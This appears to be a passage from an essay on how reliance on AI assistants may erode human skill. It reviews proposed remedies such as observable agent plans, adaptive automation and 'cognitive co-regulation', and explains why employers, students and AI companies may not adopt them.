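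Among other remedies, Woods recommends a diagram that shows what each agent will do next, so that people can step in before a problem grows. He is less optimistic about explanations from AI, which did not improve joint performance in research he cites.

These measures could make a joint system safer without keeping anyone skilled. For example, a driver whose satellite navigation shows the next five turns and lets her change the route can see and redirect everything it does, but she may still be unable to cross the city when it fails. The slides explain how people and agents coordinate, but not how crews would keep the expertise they need to reconfigure misbehaving systems.

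Observability might help people learn if it came with practice. For instance, the driver could guess each turn before the display showed it, and would soon see where her knowledge was weak. Adaptive automation could also provide practice by returning tasks to people, but neither of the two studies that tested manual performance afterwards found an improvement.

### Cognitive co-regulation

Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which people and AI constrain each other's part in thinking. People would set goals and make judgements about values, while AI would find patterns and explore alternatives. Gutoreva and colleagues accept some loss of skill, since people have always handed some mental work to tools. They worry about unstructured delegation, in which AI takes over the evaluation of evidence and nobody changes the person's role to keep her judgement in use.

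One proposal is to require AI systems to justify their claims, draw on varied sources, and prompt users to check an answer when the stakes are high. For instance, an AI assistant might show a loan officer two conflicting credit reports instead of a single recommendation. This would probably give her more practice at weighing evidence. But if she could ask the assistant which report to believe, she might get no more practice than before.

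The proposal is too general to test as a whole. Gutoreva and colleagues promise design principles for engineers and governance bodies, but do not state them specifically enough for an engineer to follow. Researchers could test individual features. For example, they could give the conflicting reports to a randomly chosen half of a group of loan officers, then later ask all the officers to judge new applications alone.

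### Why people may not adopt these remedies

Most of these remedies are slower or less convenient now, and they protect an ability that people may need only later. Students spent 13 per cent longer with the Turkish hint-giving chatbot than with the ordinary one, and the AI tutor in Tennessee added more than a minute and a half per question in the first exercise. An employer that pays for practice may also lose the worker to a competitor that does not. A binding rule reduces this problem because every employer has to pay, as US airlines do for simulator training, but comparable rules rarely cover office workers.

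AI companies have reasons to avoid such designs. Liu and colleagues write that current AI systems are optimised to give instant, complete answers and almost never refuse except on safety grounds. If a company's chatbot required users to show their own work first, the company could lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot answered right away.

A student doing homework can switch to an ordinary chatbot in seconds. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem because their students worked on laptops that the researchers supplied, and staff made sure nobody opened another website. The students who used an ordinary chatbot in the experiment did not think they had learned less, so they would have had little reason to switch back.
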